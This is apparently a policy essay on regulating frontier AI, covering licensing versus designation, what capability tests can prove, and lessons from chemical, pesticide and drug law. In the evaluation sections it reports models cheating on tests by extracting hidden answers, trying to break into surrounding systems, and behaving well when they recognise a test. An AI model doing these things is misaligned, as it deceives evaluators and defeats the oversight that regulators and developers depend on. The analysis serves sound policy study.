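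That conclusion depends on being able to stop them. Suppose withdrawal costs nothing but fails one time in three, and when it fails, a dangerous Larch does 900 of damage in each of the next five years. The expected extra loss is 0.2 × 1/3 × 4,500, or 300, which cancels the gain. At any higher failure rate, the regulator should block Larch in advance. Withdrawal would almost always fail if people had already copied the weights, and it might fail if the system had escaped its developer's control. In those cases, greater uncertainty favours licensing, at least if the bad surprises could be much larger than the good ones.

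Developers can also make withdrawal harder on purpose. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp and then began integrating it with its own platform, making a break-up costlier. They show that a firm free to choose the cost of reversal will set it higher than is best for society. An AI developer could raise the cost of withdrawing Larch by building it into hospital software or by publishing its weights. A regulator could respond by allowing release only if Larch can be switched off, and by requiring separate approval before the developer publishes the weights.

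The threat of later review can also improve a firm's behaviour. Facebook limited message forwarding on WhatsApp to reduce misinformation. Ottaviani and Wickelgren explain this as an attempt to win policymakers' goodwill. Larch's developer might keep strong safeguards in place to avoid designation.

But the same threat can deter useful projects. Suppose a less profitable system earns its developer 10 a year, with a 20% chance that the regulator will order it off the market after the first year. Complying with the order would cost 300. Over six years the developer expects 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300, or −10, so it drops the project even if society would have gained a lot. The regulator could promise not to reopen its decision, or pay compensation if it does. For AI, compensation seems much safer, since a promise would have prevented the regulator from acting when researchers found Larch's new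 problem six months after release. The largest developers probably need neither, because their systems are profitable enough to justify the risk of review.

### Bans without proof of harm

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask when the law should let a regulator ban a product after an inconclusive investigation. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and searching for harm the product might do. More searching makes the firm more likely to discover the harm but less likely to finish the product. As a real example of this conflict, they cite OpenAI, which promised a team on long-term risks 20% of the company's computing resources, failed to deliver them, and later disbanded the team.

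The regulator can investigate only after the product reaches the market. It can ban the product or fine the firm once it knows how much harm the product does, but it cannot fine the firm without proof. It cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profits.

Suppose the product is worth 1 to consumers and earns a profit of 1, so society should keep it if the expected harm is below 2. The right rule depends on the expected harm:

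- Below 1, the regulator would leave the product alone, so the power to ban without proof makes no difference.
- Between 1 and 2, the regulator would ban a product that society should keep, so the law should withhold the power.
- Above 2, the product does more harm than good on average, so the law should grant the power.

A 1% chance of a harm of 300 is an expected harm of 3, so the power can be justified even when the product is probably safe.

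These rules lead the regulator to good decisions but remove the firm's reason to look for harm. When the expected harm is below 2, the product stays on the market unless someone proves serious harm, so anything the firm discovers can only lead to a fine or a ban. When the expected harm is above 2, the firm might want to show that its product is less harmful than people expect. But the regulator places no value on the profits that a successful investigation would save, so it investigates enough only if it can expect large fines. Those fines must take the firm's entire profit, which leaves the firm with nothing to gain from keeping its product on the market.

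If the expected harm is above 1, the law can restore the incentive by allowing bans without proof, keeping fines below the firm's profit and limiting the regulator's investigations. The firm then searches for evidence because it wants to avoid a ban and can keep some of its earnings. However, these rules also lead the regulator to make worse decisions.

Figueroa and colleagues calculate when getting a firm to search for harm is worth the resulting distortion in the regulator's decisions, using the same values for profit and consumer benefit. At an expected harm of 1.49, an ideal firm would devote 40% of its resources to the search, but inducing this would distort the regulator's decisions too much, so under the best available law the firm doesn't search. At 1.65, the best law allows bans without proof, and the firm devotes 38% of its resources to the search. The products are hypothetical,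 so the sudden jump in search matters more than the level of expected harm at which it occurs.

The result only partly supports licensing. When a regulator bans every unproven product, investigates nothing and leaves the firm some profit, it is in effect running a licensing regime, and the firm searches more than is good for society. Figueroa and colleagues regard putting the whole burden of proof on the firm as inefficient, because it excludes investigation by the regulator.

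Only some of the economists' assumptions fit AI. They assume that the product does no harm while the regulator investigates, which is far too optimistic for a system that could help with a biological attack. They also assume that the product is hard to modify, but a developer can often add safeguards to an AI system after release. Their model makes all findings public, although they expect that a regulator would be more cautious if firms could hide them. They also warn that one of the model's mathematical conditions may not hold for technologies whose capabilities jump suddenly, in which case the same law could lead to several different outcomes.

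### Developers in a race

Competition makes testing more expensive because a developer that slows down may lose the market. If the delay from the perfect test that costs 1 gives a rival a 20% chance of taking all of Larch's customers, testing is worth 0.8 × 95 − 1, or 75, compared with 99 for an immediate release under designation. A licensing law that makes both companies run the same test protects the careful one from losing customers because of the delay, but not from losing them to a rival outside the law's reach.

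Figueroa and colleagues also studied two firms competing for a whole market. Each devotes less to looking for harm than a firm without a rival would, but together they may still be more likely to find it. In their numerical example, a single firm devotes 47.5% of its resources to the search and has a 47.5% chance of finding the harm. If small differences in effort usually decide the winner, two competing firms devote nothing to the search. If luck plays a large enough part, each devotes 29.2%, and the chance that at least one finds the harm is 49.9%.

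This assumes that a discovery by either firm reveals the harm of whichever product wins. The assumption is reasonable for a danger common to all large language models, such as help with well-known pathogens, but much weaker for a flaw that comes from one developer's training data.

### Which systems developers submit

A licensing authority sees only the systems that developers choose to submit, so its standard of proof affects which systems it receives as well as which it approves. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, calculated how strict a test must be to deter bad applicants. Suppose Larch's developer privately knows Larch is dangerous. If the test costs 1 and approval is worth 100, applying is worthwhile only if Larch has more than a 1% chance of passing. A test that wrongly passes dangerous systems at most 1% of the time would therefore deter the developer.

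In general, the permitted error rate is the cost of the test divided by the value of approval. Tetenov puts this at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before a medicine's approval. AI tests may cost far less relative to the value of a release. If a test costs $1 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the error rate can be at most 0.1%. An application fee that raised the total cost to $100 million would allow an error rate of 10%, but it would also keep out small developers with safe systems.

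*Statistical hypothesis testing and private information* (Tetenov, 2013) sets out three conditions for this kind of deterrence. Applicants must benefit from approval even if their product is harmful, know something about its quality that the regulator does not, and pay for the data in advance. AI developers often meet all three. But a strict test cannot deter a developer that sincerely believes a dangerous system is safe, so the test must still detect such systems when they are submitted.

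Under designation, the standard of proof affects which systems developers release. A developer that knows Larch is dangerous expects to earn 80 if the agency catches it 20% of the time, so only a fine above 400 would deter it. If a higher standard of proof cut the agency's success rate to 5%, the fine would have to exceed 1,900, which the developer may not have. Figueroa and colleagues allow for this by capping fines at the firm's profit.

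Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run costly public experiments before applying. Firms with the best private information and early results tend to apply first, while others keep testing or give up. The regulator can deter the worst products, but even a strict standard cannot screen out those just below it.

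The regulator can also learn about a product from how long the firm tested it. When testing is expensive, a firm with a weak product is tempted to apply early, so the regulator rejects more early applications. It can be more trusting of a firm that has paid for long testing. Carpenter and Ting therefore predict that false clearances after short testing will be more common among large firms, whose testing costs are low, and that false clearances after long testing will be more common among small firms. They found support for this in FDA drug approvals. An AI authority should probably be wary of a quick application from a large developer, since more testing would have cost the developer little.

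### Ways around the rules

A sharp threshold rewards developers that stop just below it. Suppose obtaining a licence costs 6 in testing and delay, and training Larch with more than 10^25 operations would raise its earnings from 100 to 104. The developer will stop at 9.9 × 10^24. This may make Larch less dangerous, but the developer could make up the difference with better algorithms or data, which could leave the danger unchanged. Designation creates a weaker incentive to stay small if the agency rarely acts, since a 1% chance of losing 100 costs the developer only 1 on average.

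Legislators can reduce the incentive by adding duties in several smaller steps, as the FRONTIER Act does with its tiers. But each tier creates another threshold for developers to stay under. A developer could avoid continuing assessment by a verifier by keeping its three-year spending on AI development just under $10 billion, whatever its revenue. The EU's approach is harder to exploit because the Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities removes the reason to limit computing power, but it gives developers a reason to seek low scores on dangerous tasks.

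Developers can also move abroad. Collard-Wexler and colleagues point out that identical products face different rules in different places. If moving costs 4 and a licence costs 6, a developer will leave a country whose law covers only training on its territory. If the law covers every system sold there, moving helps only if the developer also gives up its customers in that country. A developer that earns 60 of its 100 there will stay and comply. The EU's rules work this way because they apply to models on the EU market. A training licence is easier to escape, since a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Neither kind of rule can stop people downloading weights published abroad.

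A developer may also use a system only internally. Suppose using Larch inside the company is worth 60, sales would add another 40, and only release requires a licence. Suppose also that a bad test result would lead the authority to stop internal use. The developer will then apply only if the chance that Larch is dangerous is below 39%. Above that, it earns more by keeping Larch in-house and untested, so the licence would lead developers to keep the riskiest systems where the authority does not see them.

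The legislature could promise that a bad result will never affect internal use. The developer would then apply unless the chance of danger was above 97.5%, but it could keep using a system it knew to be dangerous. Alternatively, the law could require a licence for internal use too. An unlicensed Larch would then earn nothing, so the developer would apply unless the chance of danger was above 99%. This only works if the authority can find out that Larch exists, which is harder when the developer has no customers who might report it.

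## Test results and whether they can place a model above or below a danger line

Even if a law gets developers to run the right tests and report them honestly, someone still has to decide what the results prove. Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. If Larch correctly explains a dangerous laboratory procedure, it has the knowledge. If it fails, it may lack that knowledge, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions, given it too few tools or stopped too early. Researchers call drawing out what a model can do "elicitation".

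Suppose Larch has a 20% chance of being over the danger line before anyone tests it, and the tests wrongly report a dangerous capability in 1% of safe models. The meaning of a result then depends on how good the testers are:

| Chance that testers would find the capability if Larch had it | Chance that Larch is over the line if they find nothing | Chance that Larch is over the line if they report the capability |
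|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 96% |
| 50% | 11% | 93% |
| 20% | 17% | 83% |

If testers would find the capability half the time when it is present, a positive result is enough for an agency to designate Larch under a 90% standard, but a negative result is not quite enough for the developer to win a licence. If a false clearance is 999 times as bad as a false halt, the risk must be below 1 in 1,000 to justify clearance. For a negative result to bring the risk that low, the testers would need a 99.6% chance of finding the capability. Nobody can measure that chance directly for a new model, because they would already have to know what the model can do.

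The regulator therefore has the easier case to prove, because it needs only one sound demonstration that a model is above the line, while the developer has to rule out methods that nobody has tried. This partly offsets the regulator's burden of proof under designation, provided the agency has access to the model and staff skilled enough to test it.

Positive results can mislead too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also did well on that version, which is much better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

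### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a real novice trial of the kind Larch lacks. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

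The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps when each step was compared separately. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

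A single success proves very little when the danger line concerns how much a model helps novices. The regulator could cite four people who completed the sequence with a model, but the developer could reply that five did it without one. The regulator therefore needs a comparison group as much as the developer does, and it loses most of the advantage it has when the question is only what a model can do.

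Whether either party could meet its burden with this trial depends on how much help the law counts as substantial. Hong and colleagues estimate an 85.5% chance that models help at all with a typical task. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their interval implies about a 13% chance that models at least double the success rate and about a 1% chance that they at least triple it.

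| Danger line | Chance that the models are over it | More-likely-than-not standard | 90% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any help | 85.5% | Over the line | Neither party can prove its case |
| Success rate doubles | About 13% | Below the line | Neither party can prove its case |
| Success rate triples | About 1% | Below the line | Below the line |

A developer could therefore use the trial to get a licence if the law set the line at tripling. If the line were at doubling and the standard were 90%, neither the developer would get its licence nor the agency its designation. A statute that uses the word "substantial" instead of a number leaves the choice of line to whoever interprets it.

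The trial was less decisive than these figures make it look. Hong and colleagues devised the pooled analysis after the trial, because so few people finished the core tasks. They had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 700 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

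The participants may also not have got the most out of the models. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for analysis. A determined attacker might practise for much longer. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the one task common enough to analyse, so practice may matter less than it seems. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, which is what a developer would need for a licence.

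The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. An authority that required a trial like this for every model would delay each release by months. If it accepted old trials instead, it would judge new models by what older ones could do.

### Three readings of the same tests

Some danger lines concern what a model can do on its own, so testers need no volunteers, but scoring can still be difficult. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

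Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. For example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to a task. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (lower and upper bounds 13 and 11,400) when METR discarded them, and over 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

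If the law set the danger line at 40 hours, Sol would be below it by the first method and above it by the other two, even though all three methods use the same answers from the model. A developer seeking a licence would cite the 11.3-hour result, while an agency seeking a designation would cite the 270-hour result.

How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the danger line. A model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do a week of engineering, so a line about automating research should probably count cheating as failure. But stealing the answer requires the model to find and use a weakness in its surroundings, which could be the most important result of the test for a line about cyberattacks or escape from control. The law or the regulator should choose the scoring method before testing starts, because once the results are in, both sides will know which method suits them.

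METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That inference is reasonable, but a danger line exists partly to catch models that break the trend, and the trend is weak legal proof that a particular model has not done so.

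Outside tests may also be less independent than a court would like. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. When METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had access for ten business days, used five tasks and did not try to verify compliance with any Anthropic threshold (METR, 2026). A law that relies on outside evaluators to verify compliance has to assign them that job explicitly and give them enough time and the right to publish.

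### Models that recognise tests

Results are even harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model's ability to recognise tests mainly weakens evidence that it is safe. Suppose a model would break a safety rule in 5% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises none, the chance that it behaves perfectly in 300 independent tests is about 1 in 5 million. If it recognises 95% of them, the chance is 47%, so a perfect record would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in real tasks. Bad behaviour in a test remains good evidence for a regulator, though the developer could argue that the model misbehaved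 only because the situation looked artificial.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests that gave a model the chance to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. It reported that, without production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI regards Astra as its best-aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended, and it may well be right. But a model that recognised it was being tested would also have made no attempts.

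METR found Sol's visible misconduct somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned that they have learned to avoid detection. A developer that must prove safety would then struggle to do so with test scores, because a bad score counts against the model and even a perfect one proves little. METR thinks resolving this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide. Under either regime, the authority would therefore need records of how the developer trained and monitored the model.

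### The burden in developers' own frameworks

AI companies have already had to decide what to do when tests are inconclusive, because their voluntary safety frameworks contain danger lines. Anthropic faced this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections if a model reached a danger line, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes tests that included trials of help with acquiring biological weapons, attacks by expert testers and long virology tasks. These tests did not rule out the level of help that the policy was meant to guard against.

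Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters to block help with weapons and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. The company said it had not determined whether the model needed these protections. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that in such cases of doubt "we want to bias towards caution".

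Under this approach, as in a licensing regime, whoever claims the model is safe bears the burden of persuasion. But the consequence of failing is much milder, because the model still goes on sale, with extra protections. Adding those protections unnecessarily costs Anthropic some money and blocks some legitimate questions, so even a small probability of danger justifies the precaution.

On 7 August 2026, after several days of strong test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter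 security controls and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training.

By 1 September, expert-led tests had shown that Astra could find unknown flaws in a protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. OpenAI then designated Astra as Critical, 25 days after saying that it could not rule this out. It had first taken temporary precautions because Astra had not been shown to be safe, but it based the designation on demonstrated danger. The FRONTIER Act's provisional and final orders follow a similar sequence.

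OpenAI still released Astra two days after the designation, with new safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities, as its *Safety overview* (2026) and earlier announcement explain. The question then became whether the safeguards would hold rather than what Astra could do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and monitoring are supposed to catch the other 8.5%. The claim that attackers cannot get past all of these layers is another claim of absence, and it is hard to prove for the same reason as before.

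That September, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 above one danger line and below another. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern making new ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts.

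A specific weakness is better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than a report that testers found nothing. If designing a new weapon requires a kind of judgement that Opus 5.5 reliably gets wrong, trying other prompts may not help an attacker much. This argument fails if the user can supply that judgement or if the weapon can be made without it.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one reduces the testing needed, but mistakes can carry over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation also relied on comparison, concluding that the model was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. If the first judgement in such a chain was wrong, the later ones probably are too. Small improvements also add up, since five successive improvements of 5% produce a model about 28% better than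 the original. An authority could require full testing after a set number of comparisons.

Developers also set the danger lines themselves. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section on its updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objects that an earlier revision replaced significant help to attackers with the ability to stand in for scarce human experts, which is strictly harder to meet. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet judged it below CB-2. That judgement would have been harder to defend under the older wording as thezvi describes it. Thresholds need revision as knowledge improves, but a company that bears the burden of proof can make its case easier by changing the threshold. A statute would take that power away from the company, but the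 regulator would then have to keep the threshold up to date.

Even a fixed line is little use if the tests stop distinguishing between models. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's assessment, thezvi complains that models now reach the top of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company has to rely on general impressions. Judgement is then unavoidable, but the law can still specify whose judgement counts and require reasons that someone else can check.

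### What a safety case adds

A safety case can combine test results with other reasons to think a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. Because a safety case covers only a stated use, Larch's developer could rely on safeguards even if it cannot prove that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves open whether Opus 4 is dangerous and argues that its safeguards meet the standard for a dangerous model. This approach makes the uncertain capability tests less important, and the developer can keep testing the safeguards as attackers find new methods.

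Suppose there is a 20% chance that Larch has dangerous knowledge, a 10% chance that its filters fail against a serious attacker, and a 10% chance that monitoring misses the attack. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.2%. A capability test alone could not have shown this. But a method that gets past the filters may also get past the monitoring. If monitoring misses half of the attacks that get through the filters, the chance rises to 1%. A reviewer should therefore spend at least as much effort on whether the layers can fail together as on how well each one works.

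The August risk report applies similar reasoning to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It claims that severe and pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The strength of the case depends on what these phrases mean. If they meant a 2% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of mitigation, the remaining risk would be up to 0.8%, eight times a threshold of 1 in 1,000. A developer could therefore fail to meet its burden even if all its claims were true. The law should require numbers or defined ranges for the main claims, even if the numbers are rough.

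The report also claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the important ways harm could happen. Tests can support most of the other claims, but they do little to show that Anthropic hasn't missed a danger. The best available check is probably to have outside reviewers look for missed dangers. The report includes a review by Claude, but this is no substitute for outside reviewers.

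Safety cases are more useful under licensing than under designation. If a reviewer finds that Larch's monitoring misses half of all attacks, the developer loses an essential part of its argument and may not get its licence. A designating agency that finds the same flaw still has to prove that Larch is dangerous, because the flaw only undermines the developer's argument that it is safe. Congress could narrow this gap by requiring a safety case whenever tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, and by letting the agency impose temporary limits if the case is missing or unsound. The agency would then need proof of danger only to make the limits permanent.

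## The record in chemicals, medicines and finance

Laws on chemicals, medicines and finance have assigned the burden of proof for decades, so there is some record of how each way of assigning it has worked. It is more useful to compare products that a single law or agency treats differently, or the same products before and after a law changed, than to compare industries. A pesticide and an insurance company differ in so many other ways that comparing them reveals little.

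### Asbestos and the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to restrict or ban chemicals. The law was a designation regime for the roughly 60,000 chemicals already on the market. Companies could keep selling them unless the EPA showed an "unreasonable risk".

The EPA also struggled to get evidence, because it had to demonstrate certain risks before it could ask companies for data on toxicity and exposure, according to *Chemical Regulation*, a 2013 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. By 2013 the EPA had banned or limited five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals, out of tens of thousands. In 1994 the GAO had counted nine, possibly because that figure included new chemicals.

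The EPA's most ambitious attempt was its asbestos rule. The agency announced in 1979 that it was considering one, and a panel reviewed more than 100 studies. Ten years later, EPA's *Asbestos* (1989) set out a phased ban on almost all asbestos products. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 lives over 13 years if future benefits were discounted, or 202 if they were not. It put the cost at $450 million to $800 million, which is $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life.

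In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The court accepted that asbestos is toxic and that the EPA could use the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) against a problem affecting many industries. But TSCA required the agency to use the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection, and the EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. The court said it should also have calculated the costs and benefits of each option in between, such as warning labels and workplace controls.

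The judges also objected that the EPA had not weighed the harm from substitutes, some of which cause cancer. They objected to its ban on asbestos pipe, which would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The agency had defended that cost by pointing to later lives that it had not counted. The EPA also planned to ban some products that had no substitute yet and to grant exemptions if none appeared. The court said the prospect of exemptions could not lighten the EPA's own burden of justifying the bans, because companies would have to justify each exemption.

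Under a similar AI law, an agency that wanted to stop Larch would have to estimate how much danger would remain with better filters, with restricted access and with closer monitoring. It would also have to assess the rival models that Larch's users would switch to. Few regulators could do this before the next model came out.

The Environmental Law Reporter (1992) reports that the court did let the EPA ban asbestos products that companies had already stopped making.

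Rothschild (2024) writes that TSCA was long considered a dead letter after this defeat and that the EPA never again used the original act to try to prohibit a chemical's use. The ruling is probably only part of the explanation, because the EPA had restricted just five existing chemicals in the 15 years before it. GAO found in 1994 that the agency generally preferred to deal with chemical risks under other laws, and *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) points out that the agency spent the early years building its inventory and reporting systems. The best evidence that the burden of proof was to blame is that EPA officials told GAO in 2006 that the act's legal standards generally discouraged them from using their powers. The asbestos case makes their explanation believable, although officials have an obvious reason to blame the law for their inaction.

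### New chemicals and the 2016 amendment

Under TSCA's separate rules for new chemicals, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making one, and the agency could restrict or ban it before it reached the market. This resembled licensing, except that the company did not have to test the chemical first and could begin production if the EPA did nothing. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of the notices included any health or safety test data. GAO concluded in 2005 that the agency lacked the data to be sure of identifying the risks of new chemicals.

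The arrangement also favoured old chemicals over new ones that might have been safer. An AI law could easily have the same flaw. If Larch stayed on the market without review while a safer successor had to wait for a licence, customers would have a reason to stay with Larch.

Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. It set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and required the EPA to make a formal determination on new ones before companies can manufacture them, as GAO explained in 2023. Companies can no longer proceed just because the EPA hasn't objected, so the rules for new chemicals are now much closer to licensing.

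The EPA must still show that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk. But Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement, told the agency to judge the risk before considering costs, and let it order tests without first writing a rule. The remedies still range from labels to a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*.

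In 2024 the EPA issued final rules on five existing chemicals, as many as in the act's first 40 years. One was the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The burden of persuasion had not shifted, so the increase probably came from the lower standard, the deadlines, easier access to data and an administration that wanted to act. Industry groups challenged several of the rules in court, so some may not last.

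This suggests that an agency can carry the burden if the rest of the statute helps it, which is encouraging for supporters of designation. However, Congress took 40 years to fix the law.

### Two procedures inside REACH

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has contained both regimes since 2007. Companies must register data on any substance they make or import at a rate of at least a tonne a year. This gives European authorities much of what GAO was still asking Congress in 2009 to consider giving the EPA.

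Under the authorisation procedure, officials first identify a substance as one of very high concern and put it on a list. After a cut-off date, a company may use the substance only with permission. To get permission, it must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Under the restriction procedure, the authorities must show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk.

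European judges have read the applicant's burden strictly. In 2016 the European Commission authorised the continued use of two lead chromate pigments, and Sweden sued because it believed alternatives were available. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019. It held that an applicant does not meet its burden if uncertainty remains about the alternatives, and the EU's highest court upheld the result in 2021.

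The default favored companies much more than the burden of proof did. A company that applies on time may keep using a listed substance until the Commission decides, however long that takes. An AI law with the same rule would let Larch stay on sale while officials read its safety case, which would remove much of the protection that people expect from licensing.

Restriction has the large advantage that the authorities can deal with a whole class of substances at once. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", in one measure. Under authorisation, each company would have had to apply for its own uses.

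The effects of authorisation and restriction are hard to compare because officials choose which procedure to use. In 2023, for example, the Commission asked the EU's chemicals agency to prepare a restriction on chromium compounds that had been going through authorisation. If one procedure produces more bans, the reason may be the substances that officials send through it rather than the procedure itself.

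REACH shows that a law can use designation to decide who needs a licence. Under a similar law for AI, the authority would first have to show that models like Larch can give dangerous help with biology. Each developer would then have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Developers of harmless models would not have to apply, but the authority would have to complete the first step quickly.

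### Pesticides, where the maker keeps the burden

American pesticide law is a better comparison with TSCA because the EPA runs both. Under pesticide law, the maker bears the burden of persuasion even when the EPA seeks to cancel a product's registration. In 1988 Congress required makers of older pesticides to supply modern data and pay fees to keep selling them. The review ended in 2008 and covered 613 groups of related pesticides. Companies gave up 229 of these, or 37%, before the EPA finished assessing them. Over a longer period, the EPA had restricted five existing chemicals under TSCA.

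Some of the difference comes from the products. Pesticides are designed to kill living things, and there are far fewer of them than industrial chemicals. Many of the 229 probably disappeared because their sales did not justify the cost of new tests. Putting the burden on companies removes more old products, but some of those may have been harmless.

The EPA has also found a faster way to cancel registrations. In 2008 it gave the insecticide flubendiamide a conditional registration. Its makers agreed to supply more data and to request cancellation themselves if the EPA later found unreasonable harm to the environment. In January 2016 the EPA told them it had found such harm. Bayer, one of the makers, refused to withdraw the product, but the hearing that followed was mainly about whether the companies had kept their agreement. The EPA's appeals board upheld the cancellation that July.

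A conditional licence for Larch could work the same way. The authority might allow limited release on condition that the developer completes the novice trial within six months and withdraws Larch if the trial shows that it more than doubles novices' success rate. If the developer later refused to withdraw it, the authority would have to prove only the trial result and the developer's promise. The developer could keep that promise only if it had not published the weights.

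### The 1962 drug amendments

Under a 1938 American law, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected to its safety. The 1962 amendments reversed this default by making companies wait for approval, and also required them to prove that the drug worked.

Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market under the old law by repeatedly asking the company for more evidence. A determined official could therefore keep an unsafe drug from being cleared even before the burden of proof changed, but a law should not depend on a reviewer like Kelsey being assigned the application.

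The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known criticism of the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that the number of drugs introduced with a new active ingredient fell from just over 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. He used earlier trends in the market for medicines to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed nearly all of the fall to them.

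Peltzman also looked for benefits from the amendments. He reasoned that if many drugs from before 1962 were useless, doctors would have learned this and stopped prescribing them. He found little sign that doctors abandoned the older drugs more often than drugs approved under the amendments. He concluded that the amendments hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

Critics mainly pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall around 1960, before Congress acted, and that a count of new drugs treats a minor variation on an existing medicine as equal to a breakthrough. In a 1975 comment on the article, McGuire, Nelson and Spavins also challenged how Peltzman measured gains and losses to consumers.

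A comparison with Britain separates the law's effect from other causes more convincingly. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s. It fell about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. If America would otherwise have followed the British trend, regulation roughly halved the number of new drugs per dollar of American research, a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

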